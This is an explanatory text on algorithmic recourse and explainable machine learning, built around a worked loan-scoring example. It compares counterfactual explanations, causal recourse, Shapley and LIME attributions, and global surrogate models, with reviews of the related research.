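Extra income can raise the score if debt stays fixed but lower it if debt responds to income. Applicant 8 has an income of 55, a debt of 10, a clean file and a score of 55. With the debt fixed, another 1,000 euros of income raises the score to 56. If the extra income also raises the debt to 10.25, Applicant 8 loses the bonus and the score falls to 45.75.

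### Backtracking counterfactuals

An intervention changes a variable regardless of what would normally cause it. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every equation and changes the background conditions. Suppose A's debt had been 8. Under an intervention, A's income is still 38 and the score is 30. Under backtracking, the debt could have been 8 for several reasons, such as a lower background term, perhaps from more careful habits, or an income of 14, since 0.25 × 14 + 4.5 = 8. With the lower income, A's score would have been 6.

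de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, consider backtracking natural for diagnosis, which asks what circumstances would have had to differ, and interventions natural for advice. Unrestricted backtracking can change any background condition, including irrelevant ones. They therefore let the analyst choose a scope, meaning the set of conditions that may differ. The scope determines which explanations A could get:

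| Background conditions that may differ | What would have gone with a score of 40 |
|---|---|
| Income only | An income of 59.3 and a debt of 19.3 |
| Debt only | Nothing: even with no debt, A would score 38 |
| Debt and bill | A debt of 8 and no unpaid bill |

The analyst must also decide how plausible each alternative background is, which ordinary data can't settle. de Aguas and Jullum suggest trying several settings.

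A test of the method used census data and a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For people with a negative prediction, the test allowed only the background conditions for education to differ. In the alternatives where the prediction became positive, education was higher with an average probability of 99.6 per cent. Working hours were also longer with a probability of 76.6 per cent, and the occupation was different with a probability of 63.3 per cent, because both respond to education in the causal model. Using such a result as advice would also require showing that people can change these features together and that doing so works.

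### Better prospects or only a better score

Suppose A borrows 6,000 euros from a friend, uses the money to reduce the debt on file to 8,000 euros, and settles the bill. The score rises to 40 and A gets the loan, but A still owes 14,000 euros in total and is hardly more likely to repay the bank. Researchers call this gaming, as opposed to improvement, which is a change in the real outcome the model predicts, in this case repayment.

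König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, show that recourse by intervention can also recommend gaming, because it is designed only to change the model's decision. For example, cough drops relieve a cough and so may change a prediction that somebody has Covid, but they don't cure the infection.

Their method, ICR, looks for the cheapest action that makes a good real outcome likely enough:

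minimise cost(a), such that P(good outcome after a, given the person's features) ≥ γ

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) required both improvement and approval by the model. König and colleagues later dropped the second requirement because it could rule out easier ways to improve that would not lead to approval. They instead use causal knowledge to ensure that the model's scores after the action match the real chances of a good outcome. The probability of approval is then at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the cut-off. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, that is 90 per cent.

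Banks and applicants both benefit when the bank recommends changes that make applicants more likely to repay, rather than changes that only improve the model's prediction (gaming). If a bank promises to honour gaming, it commits itself to approving people who are still likely to default. If it makes no such promise, applicants may follow its advice and still be refused because it has since updated its model. A real improvement should count in an applicant's favour under any accurate model.

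König and colleagues compared recourse methods on four simulated or partly simulated datasets with known causal relationships. In three of them, people could game the model by changing its prediction without improving the real outcome. On those three, ordinary counterfactuals and recourse by intervention led to almost no improvement. For applicants to a programming job, both methods recommended only changes to their GitHub profiles, such as more contributions, while improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) recommended a degree or work experience. Other models trained on the same data usually rejected people who had followed the gaming advice but nearly always accepted those who had followed ICR. ICR's actions took more effort, and the experiments assumed correct causal knowledge.

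Gaming also makes the model less accurate. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. As more people do this, the bank's predictions get worse, it retrains the model, and the old advice stops working. The researchers look for a stable model, one that wouldn't change if the bank retrained it on people's responses to it. In tests on loan data and Taiwanese credit-card data, the stable model's advantage over a model that ignored these responses grew as people responded more strongly. However, when responses were strong, repeated full retraining never reached a stable model for the loan data.

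The argument for improvement is strong in lending, where the bank can eventually observe who repays. It is weaker where the outcome is vague, as König and colleagues acknowledge for hiring. They also accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. Improvement advice doesn't help a person contest a decision. If a model refuses somebody entry to an event because it associates their country of origin with Covid, advice to get vaccinated hides the reason for the refusal, which a counterfactual that changes the country would reveal.

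### What people can change, and at what cost

A search can hold some features fixed, such as place of birth, and let others move only one way, such as age. A causal model also distinguishes features that can't change from those that nobody can set directly but that can change in response to other features. In one test, Avasarala and colleagues ruled out direct changes to savings, as they did for age and gender. Savings still changed substantially because they responded to actions on other features, an effect that a search holding savings fixed would have missed.

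People also differ in what they can achieve, so recourse can be unfair even if the model treats everyone alike. Suppose two groups of applicants have identical files, but extra income brings extra debt only in the first group, perhaps because its members support more relatives. A member of the second group in A's position needs 16,000 euros more income, while a member of the first needs about 21,300, a third more. Comparing counterfactual distances would not reveal this difference, because the nearest counterfactual is the same for both groups.

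Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, distinguish individual fairness, where similar people get similar counterfactuals, from group fairness, where recourse is equally available to different groups. They measure group fairness by how many members of each group can reach the desired outcome and how many options they have. They cite a finding that small changes in the data can make recourse up to 20 times as costly for marginalised groups. They report that their program, which uses reinforcement learning, achieved both kinds of fairness at once on three standard datasets, with counterfactuals that were plausible and close to the original cases. But the program represents actions as direct changes to features, so it would not count the extra debt in the example above towards the cost of recourse.

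### When nobody knows the causal model

The main objection to this approach is that banks rarely have a causal model of their applicants' lives, and even excellent data may not be enough to identify the right one. Plečko and colleagues describe two causal models in which an action raises the average result from 0 to 1. In the first, people who did better than average before the action also do better than average after it. In the second, they do worse than average by the same amount. A person who scored 0.5 and needs 1 would reach 1.5 in the first model and stay at 0.5 in the second. Both models predict the same results for the population, even in a randomised experiment, so neither observational nor experimental data can show which is right.

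Circumstances also change between attempts. In another of their examples, a student fails an exam by one point, and attending office hours is worth one point. If everything else stayed the same, a student who attended would pass the second time. But sleep and stress will be different, and under the example's assumptions the chance of passing is only one half.

Researchers have proposed several ways to manage with less knowledge:

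| Approach | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the causal graph, which shows what affects what (König and colleagues) | The average effect among similar people | A correct graph and no hidden common causes |
| Vary how closely a person's luck before and after the action is related (Plečko and colleagues) | A range of chances of success | The same, and that the unmeasured influences behave as before |
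| Follow people who have acted on advice (Plečko and colleagues) | Estimates from real attempts | A correct graph, enough people, and no unmeasured difference between those who act and those who don't |
| Model only one feature and its effects (Loftus and colleagues) | The effect of that feature on the score | Correct equations for that part |
| Calculate limits from partial knowledge (de Aguas and Jullum) | A range for the answer | Correct estimates of some of the quantities involved |

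The ranges can be too wide to be useful. In the census example, de Aguas and Jullum first calculated them without knowing which people with negative predictions matched which positive alternatives. In 16 of 18 settings, the range ran from 0 to 100 per cent. When they also used the share of people who went from a negative to a positive prediction, the typical width fell to about 12 percentage points, but that share came from the fitted causal model.

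König and colleagues respond to the objection that guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible. A bank that simply passes on the nearest counterfactual also relies on a causal model, one in which no feature affects any other. For A, it could instead show how much depends on that assumption:

| Extra debt per 1,000 euros of extra income | Income A needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0 |
| 100 | 55.8 |
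| 250 | 59.3 |
| 500 | 70.0 |

Cutting the debt to 8 and settling the bill leaves A's income the same, so this plan doesn't depend on this number. For it to work, A still has to find the money without earning less or borrowing elsewhere.

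## Comparing counterfactuals with feature attribution

If the bank used feature attribution to explain why it refused A, income could come first on the list, even though the counterfactual plan to cut the debt and settle the bill doesn't change income. Both explanations are correct because they measure different things, but an applicant who received both might think one was wrong.

### Slopes, LIME and Shapley values

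The simplest attribution is the gradient, which gives each feature the slope of the score with respect to that feature at the instance. At A's position, the slope is 1 per thousand euros of income and −1 per thousand euros of debt. The bill is a yes-or-no feature and strictly has no slope, but it gets 0 because settling it would leave A's score at 24.

LIME works more like an average slope over a neighbourhood. When it fits its linear formula to the altered copies of the instance, it gives the closest copies the most weight. The formula g is the one that minimises

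loss = weighted squared gap between the model and g + a penalty if g is complicated

The result depends on how widely the copies are spread. If A's copies have debts of 13, 14 and 15 thousand euros, the fit reproduces the slopes exactly. If they instead have debts of 8, 14 and 20 thousand euros, each once with the bill unpaid and once with it settled, and the copies at 14 thousand count double, one copy gets the bonus. The fitted formula then takes off 1.42 points per thousand euros of debt and 2.5 points for the unpaid bill. But no applicant would gain 2.5 points by settling a bill, because the bank's formula adds either 10 points or nothing for it.

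Shapley values compare the instance with a reference. They require a value function v, a rule for what the model returns when only some of the instance's features are "present". In the simplest version, present features have A's values and absent ones have R's. The score starts at R's 52 and ends at A's 24 as the features switch over one by one. The Shapley value of feature j is its average effect over all possible orders:

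φⱼ = average over all orders of [v(j and the features before it) − v(the features before it)]

| Order of switching from R's values to A's | Income | Debt | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, bill | −12 | −16 | 0 |
| Income, bill, debt | −12 | −6 | −10 |
| Debt, income, bill | −12 | −16 | 0 |
| Debt, bill, income | −12 | −16 | 0 |
| Bill, income, debt | −12 | −6 | −10 |
| Bill, debt, income | −12 | −6 | −10 |
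| Average (Shapley value) | −12 | −11 | −5 |

The three values add up to the gap of −28. Income lowers the score by 12 points in every order because it doesn't interact with the other features. The 10-point bonus is split between debt and the bill, as it was in the average over A's two paths. Three features have only six possible orders, but 20 have more than two quintillion, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample.

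### The choice of baseline

The result also depends on whom the bank compares A with:

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Bill | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant R | −12 | −11 | −5 | −28 |
| Applicant 10 | −32 | +6 | 0 | −26 |
| All ten applicants, averaged | −8.5 | −4.2 | −2 | −14.7 |

Applicant 10 owes 20,000 euros, so in that comparison A's debt counts in A's favour. SHAP normally uses the third kind of baseline, a sample of the data.

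Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways of averaging over the data. The marginal version gives the absent features other people's values, even if the combination is unrealistic. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the present values. The two agree only if the features are independent. In the bank's records, the marginal average for an unpaid bill is 34.7, which is what the ten applicants would score on average if they all had an unpaid bill but kept their own income and debt. The conditional average is 36, taken over the three applicants who actually have an unpaid bill. It uses only real applicants, but Applicant 10's income of 70 raises it, so the conditional version attributes some of income's effect to the unpaid bill.

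### Why the explanations differ

| Feature | Slope at A | Shapley value against R | First counterfactual | Second counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | −12 | raise to 54 | no change |
| Debt | −1 | −11 | no change | cut to 8 |
| Bill | 0 | −5 | no change | settle |

The second counterfactual leaves the feature with the largest Shapley value unchanged and changes one whose slope is zero. The Shapley values divide up the whole 28-point gap between A and R, but A needs only 16 points to reach the cut-off and can get them without changing the feature with the largest value. Raising income to R's level, the obvious response to the list of Shapley values, would bring A's score to 36, and A would be refused again.

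The slopes describe small changes to one feature at a time, and settling the bill has no effect while A owes 14, so the slope of zero is correct. The advice to settle the bill as part of a larger plan is also correct. The Shapley value of −5 lies between the two effects the bill can have.

### Explaining a score or a decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance weights are poorly suited to explaining decisions. Their first example has three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, all equal to 1 for the case at hand:

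score = a + b + 10ac + 10bc

The decision is positive if the score is at least 1. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values for the score are 6 for a, 6 for b and 10 for c. But c never affects the decision, because the score is already high enough if a or b is present, and c adds nothing if both are absent.

An obvious remedy is to calculate the Shapley values for the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. In this example c then correctly gets 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the remedy is incomplete, because three different rules produce the same weights:

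| Rule | Weights of a, b and c | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if a or b is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing a and b together |
| Yes if a and b are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing either a or b |
| A more complicated rule with interactions | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing any one of a, b and c |

In the third rule, c changes the prediction from no to yes in some orders and from yes to no in others, so its effects cancel out.

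They found the same thing in data on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a lending platform. They simulated a system that refused applicants with a predicted default risk above 23 per cent. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. Each feature had a weight of 0.5, and replacing either with its average value would have secured the loan. When they made the system stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

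With all the features included, SHAP ranked the loan amount first for each of four refused applicants. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then listed the sets of features that, if replaced, would reverse each decision. One applicant had six such sets and another had 15, with only one set in common.

Their counterfactuals also depend on a baseline. When they replaced features with values expected of similar, approved applicants instead of the overall average, the loan amount disappeared from the explanations and low income became the main reason. A bank that uses counterfactuals still has to choose and justify the replacement values.

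### Building one kind of explanation from the other

These results suggest ways to combine the two approaches. One is to use a counterfactual as the baseline for the Shapley values, as CounterShapley does, so that features the counterfactual does not change get a value of zero. Another is to explain the decision with Shapley values and choose the baseline deliberately.

A would get the loan if either of two minimal sets of features took R's values: income and debt, or debt and the bill. Debt is in both sets, so the Shapley values for the decision assign it two thirds of the responsibility for the refusal, and income and the bill one sixth each. In the Shapley values for the score, income had the largest share.

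The shares change again if an absent feature can take any value, instead of R's. They then depend on which of A's values guarantee a refusal. An income of 38 and a debt of 14 do, because the score is 24 with or without the bill. An income of 38 and an unpaid bill also do, because even with no debt the score would be only 38. A debt of 14 and an unpaid bill don't, since a high enough income outweighs them. Income is in both pairs that guarantee a refusal, and its share is now two thirds. A bank could therefore use the same formula for dividing responsibility and truthfully name either debt or income as the main reason for the same decision.

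*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2021) proposes a third combination, which generates several counterfactuals for an instance and scores each feature by how often it changes. In A's case, income, debt and the bill tie, because each changes in two of the three counterfactuals. The scores depend on how the search chooses its counterfactuals. In the paper's test on a German credit dataset, LIME had ranked the two features that DiCE changed most often 13th and 18th of 20. DiCE favours varied counterfactuals, so it tends to change features that other methods rank low.

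### Necessary and sufficient features

The same paper defines necessity and sufficiency, two properties that people may expect of an important feature. A feature's value is necessary for a prediction to the extent that changing it alone changes the outcome, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the outcome, whatever values the other features take.

A's income is necessary in this sense, because a large enough rise reverses the refusal without any other change. No change to the debt alone or the bill alone would reverse it, so neither of those is necessary. None of the three is sufficient by itself, since A can keep any one of them unchanged and still get the loan.

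Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency by restricting the search for counterfactuals. For necessity, the search could change only one feature, and they counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. For sufficiency, the search could change every feature except that one, and they measured how far its success rate fell. They used DiCE and Wachter's search on 200 test cases from each of three datasets and tested the top three features according to LIME and SHAP.

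| Dataset | Changing one top feature alone | Holding one top feature fixed |
|---|---|---|
| German credit (20 features) | Found fewer than half of the counterfactuals, often under 30% | Made almost no difference |
| Adult income (8 features) | Usually found fewer than changing the features outside the top three | Made almost no difference |
| Lending Club (8 features) | LIME's top feature was nearly always enough for a single counterfactual | Lowered DiCE's success by less than 20 percentage points, for the top feature |

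In the Lending Club data, one feature was the lender's grade for the loan, which summarised most of the risk. LIME ranked it first in 98 per cent of cases and SHAP in 73 per cent. Without such a dominant feature, the top-ranked features were a poor guide to what would change the outcome.

Part of this is unsurprising. On the German data, changing the features outside the top three nearly always produced counterfactuals, but this compares 17 features changed together with one changed alone. Within the top three, higher-ranked features also tended to be more necessary than lower-ranked ones. The results are a problem mainly for anyone who treats an attribution as a list of things to change.

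### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper make the two properties stricter, requiring them to hold in every case instead of a share of cases. Their definitions apply to features with a limited number of values. Suppose that income can be only 38 or 54, debt only 8, 14 or 20, and the bill paid or unpaid. A's refusal then has these explanations:

| Type | What it consists of | Example for A |
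|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every refused applicant has | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | A's own values, such that replacing them with any others reverses A's decision | an income of 38 |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that guarantee approval for anybody who has them | an income of 54 with a debt of 14 |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but using only values that A lacks | a debt of 8 and no unpaid bill |
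| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that reverse the decision for A, though perhaps not for others | an income of 54 |

An income of 54 is only a credulous reason because someone with that income and a debt of 20 would score 34. A debt of 8 with a clean file is sufficient at either income.

The types follow from axioms, which are properties one might want from any method that produces counterfactuals. Some combinations are impossible. Three of the axioms are:

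- Success: the method always returns at least one explanation.
- Feasibility: an explanation lists only values that the instance already has.
- Weak Validity: putting the listed values into the instance changes the outcome.

Success requires the method to return something for A, and Feasibility requires that to be a list of A's own values, such as "income 38". Putting any of these values into A's file changes nothing, so the score stays at 24, which violates Weak Validity. A method must therefore list either the values A has now or the values A should have instead, or sometimes return nothing.

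Amgoud and Cooper prove seven impossibility results of this kind and show which combinations of axioms lead to each type of explanation. A method gives credulous sufficient reasons exactly when its explanations contain only new values and satisfy Weak Validity. Nearly all existing methods produce this type and differ only in which of these reasons they select.

Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons would suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. That may be true for categorical features, but numeric features are a problem. "An income of 38" is a necessary reason for A only because 54 is the sole alternative. If income could also be 39, changing it to 39 would leave the decision the same, so the income of 38 would no longer be a necessary reason. With realistic incomes and debts, A has no necessary reason of either type, so the bank would have to give sufficient reasons instead.

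### A theorem about guessing

Attributions might still help A to work out which way to move a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods this can be no better than guessing. The class consists of methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the instance's score and the average score over the baseline.
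- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope for each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the instance, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The theorem does not cover gradients or LIME.

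The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the instance, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the model must come from a rich enough class. For any behaviour the user has in mind near the instance, the class must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

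The user then tries to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the instance, for example that raising the feature raises the score or that it lowers it. Call the probability of recognising the first hypothesis when it is true the specificity, and the probability of recognising the second the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

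for any way of reading the attribution. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so it already does as well as the bound allows.

For example, two models that use only income might both give a score of 24 at A's income of €38,000 and 36 at R's income of €50,000. In the first, the score rises steadily with income, while in the second it falls by one point per €1,000 between €36,000 and €40,000, then rises to 36 at €50,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 24 − 36 = −12 in both models. The attribution alone therefore doesn't show whether earning another €1,000 would raise or lower A's score.

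This worst-case result leaves open how attributions do on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs 25 to 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, both at finding which direction of change in a feature would help and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to that feature. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

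The tests of direction used a crude reading of the attributions, in which a high value counted as a sign that raising the feature would raise the score. For A, income has an attribution of −12 against R, so this reading would suggest that more income lowers the score. But the value is negative because A earns less than R. Anyone who took that into account would get the right answer for the bank's formula, so the experiments probably make SHAP look worse than it would if its values were read carefully. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the crude reading because it resembles how published work uses attributions, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

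They recommend testing whether a score is sensitive to a feature by changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Single-feature curves and counterfactual searches also run the model on changed inputs, which is a strong argument for them when the user wants to know what a change would do.

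Later researchers have added to the theorem more than they have disputed it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the failures it demonstrates involve complicated models, which a simple summary could hardly capture, and proves that attributions also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving attributions to groups of features. Grouping debt with the bill, as in the first comparison of A with R, means nobody has to decide how to split the bonus.

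In *Attribution-Based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that no method that returns a single explanation, whether LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual method, can in general both always point towards a change that works and give similar explanations to similar people. For example, the applicants who owed 11 and 12 were similar but received very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning several explanations at once, the same remedy as for those two applicants.

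### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods also often disagree with one another. A 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the 2021 tests by Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, the methods differed most on a model with over 200 features that predicted hospital admissions. LIME gave the most importance to the patients' main complaints, SHAP to their demographic details, and DiCE to the measurements taken on arrival.

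More recent evidence comes from oil and gas exploration. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, applied LIME and SHAP to the same 101 predictions of whether a drilling site would contain hydrocarbons. These are the numbers of cases in which each method ranked a given feature first:

| Model | Feature | LIME | SHAP |
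|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Feature 3 | 48 | 20 |
| Random forest | Feature 4 | 25 | 55 |
| Logistic regression | Feature 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | Feature 4 | 49 | 56 |

For the random forest, the two methods must have given different top features in at least 28 cases. The totals are much closer for logistic regression, whose structure is nearly linear. That fits the bank's example, where both methods give the same direction for income's effect but different results for the features that interact.

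Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. A's debt has a slope of −1, a Shapley value of −11 against R and a Shapley value of +6 against Applicant 10, and all three are correct. The disagreement becomes a problem when a report gives only the numbers. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that asks anyone who publishes attributions to state choices such as the baseline and the value function.

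*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* discusses models for which exactly calculated SHAP values give the wrong impression of which features matter more. The fault lies in the definition rather than in sampling, so a checklist won't help. The paper proposes a new definition based on abductive explanations, which are sets of values that guarantee the prediction, such as A's income and unpaid bill.

Sampling also introduces error. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP five times on one decision to show a Facebook user an advertisement. The user had liked 64 pages, and only Paul McCartney's ranked in the top three in every run. Increasing the sample eightfold made the top three stable, but each run then took 21 seconds instead of 3. Their search for counterfactuals took a tenth of a second and always gave the same result.

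Even a perfectly calculated attribution can change when the bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their average importance over many cases. If two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models can rely mainly on either one. Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking cannot then reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

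The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which brought reversals below 1 per cent. Features that the models use interchangeably are tied in the averaged ranking. However, this ranking describes the group of models, and an applicant such as A received a decision from only one of them.

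## Comparing counterfactuals with global surrogate models

Attributions and counterfactuals both explain a single decision, while a global surrogate is a simple, readable imitation of the whole model. Applicants could use a surrogate to look for ways to get a loan, but the bank would still decide with the original model.

### Building a surrogate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs, which can be real records or generated ones.
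2. Run the complex model on each input and keep its outputs as labels. The real outcomes, such as who repaid, play no part.
3. Fit a readable model to these labels, such as a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear formula.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs left out of step 3.

For decisions, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. For scores, researchers often use R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the average score.

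For the bank's ten applicants, a tree with one split gives the rule "approve if income is at least 48". The threshold differs from the earlier 50 because tree programs usually pick the midpoint between two records, but it divides the applicants in the same way. The rule therefore disagrees with the formula only on Applicant 5. This 90 per cent agreement is measured on the same records that produced the rule. Combining every applicant's income with every applicant's debt and every applicant's bill status gives 1,000 inputs, and the rule agrees with the formula on 809 of them, or 81 per cent.

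*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) described an early method called TREPAN. Many rival methods worked only with particular kinds of neural network, but TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any black-box model.

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because every split divides the records again. TREPAN generates extra inputs so that it can consider at least 1,000 before choosing each split, all of which satisfy the conditions leading to that point in the tree. It draws each feature's value separately, much like the 1,000 combinations above, so some of the generated inputs describe unlikely people.

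TREPAN also chooses which branch to split next. For each branch, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those that the tree gets wrong, then splits the branch with the highest product. In the bank's case, 111 of the 191 disagreements involve incomes below 48, so it would split that branch first. It stops when every branch almost certainly has a single outcome, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

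| Data | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the real outcomes, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also small, with 9 to 12 splits on average. They still disagreed with the networks on 4 to 14 per cent of test cases.

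### Why high fidelity does not protect A

According to the rule, A should raise their income to 48. The true score would then be 48 − 14 = 34, and the bank would refuse A again. A surrogate that matches the formula on all ten applicants can fail in the same way:

| Surrogate | Agreement on the ten applicants | What it implies for A | A's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is at least 48 | 9 | An income of 48 | 34 |
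| Approve if income minus twice the debt is at least 25 | 10 | An income of 53 | 39 |
| Approve if income is at least 48, or if income is at least 35 and debt is below 9 | 10 | A debt of 8, with the bill still unpaid | 30 |

The surrogates are wrong where their boundary differs from the model's, and most people are far from both boundaries. Of the 1,000 combinations, 264 have a true score within 5 points of the cut-off. The one-split rule agrees with the formula on 51 per cent of these, about the same as a coin toss, and on 92 per cent of the rest. This difference is not visible in the average. Anyone who makes the smallest change that satisfies a surrogate ends up exactly on its boundary, where its answers are least reliable.

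Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, measured how often such advice fails on real data. They ran the integer-programming solver of Ustun and colleagues, which handles only linear models, on linear surrogates for more complex models. One surrogate was LIME's local linear model for each person. The other was a set of linear models, each fitted to one cluster of people. The table shows how often the advice worked on the original model.

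| Data | Original model | LIME's formula | One linear model per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Neural network | 10% | 49% |
| German credit | Random forest | 26% | 16% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 99% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Random forest | 66% | 60% |
| Bail | Neural network | 92% | 88% |
| Bail | Random forest | 90% | 92% |

When the original model was linear, the solver's recommendations always worked. Running the original model on the recommended values before giving them to anyone also takes little computation, and it shows which ones are valid. A surrogate can then be used only to generate candidates.

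### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions closely and still be much less accurate than the model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs with two linear models, one fitted to the real costs and the other, the surrogate, fitted to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs. The network's R² against the real costs was 0.87, and the other linear model's was 0.78.

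A linear copy of the network can't predict costs more accurately than the ordinary linear model on the data used for fitting, because the ordinary model is already the linear formula closest to the real costs. The network predicted better because it captured patterns that a linear formula can't express, but these patterns made up only a small part of the variation in its output.

Eshbaugh then trained a network to predict California house prices, using only data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range. A linear surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 with the network's predictions, both inside that range and among the top 10 per cent of incomes. Inside the range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. Among the top incomes, the surrogate's error was 0.84 and the network's was 0.93. The surrogate's fidelity, as measured by R², therefore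 did not show that the network had become unreliable at high incomes.

This matters a great deal to someone who reads a surrogate to learn what kind of person repays a loan, but little to A, because the bank uses its model whether or not it is right.

### When a surrogate is the better tool

A's counterfactuals contain little information about how the bank treats other applicants. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) point out in *GLOBE-CE* that one person's counterfactual can make a model look unbiased when it is biased overall. The rule "Approve if income is at least 48" is bad advice for A but a reasonable one-line description of the bank's lending, and it could go into the model's documentation along with its fidelity.

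A larger tree can also expose a strange rule. Among people with a clean file and an income between 40 and 50, the bank approves exactly those who owe 10 or less. An auditor who found this branch could ask why the bank should refuse such a person over another thousand euros of debt. Someone reading refusals one at a time might take much longer to notice the pattern.

The auditor would then have to check the rule on the original model, because a surrogate can rely on features that the model never uses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through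 race's correlation with age and criminal history. An auditor with access to the model can change one feature at a time and see whether the output changes. This would show whether the model uses race directly, but a model that doesn't use race can still produce very different results for different racial groups.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. She argues that readable models predict just as well, at least for structured data such as a bank's records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped more because it revealed errors in the data. A model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending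 as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If 1 per cent of those entries contain a typing error, most people's COMPAS forms contain at least one.

Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, so nobody can rely on any particular one.

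This is a strong argument against giving A a surrogate, but it is weaker against counterfactuals. "You would have got the loan with an income of 54" is incomplete, but it is exactly true of the bank's formula. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) accept that a faithful explanation may be incomplete, but they group counterfactuals with the post-hoc explanations they regard as unfaithful. That seems too harsh for a counterfactual that the bank has checked.

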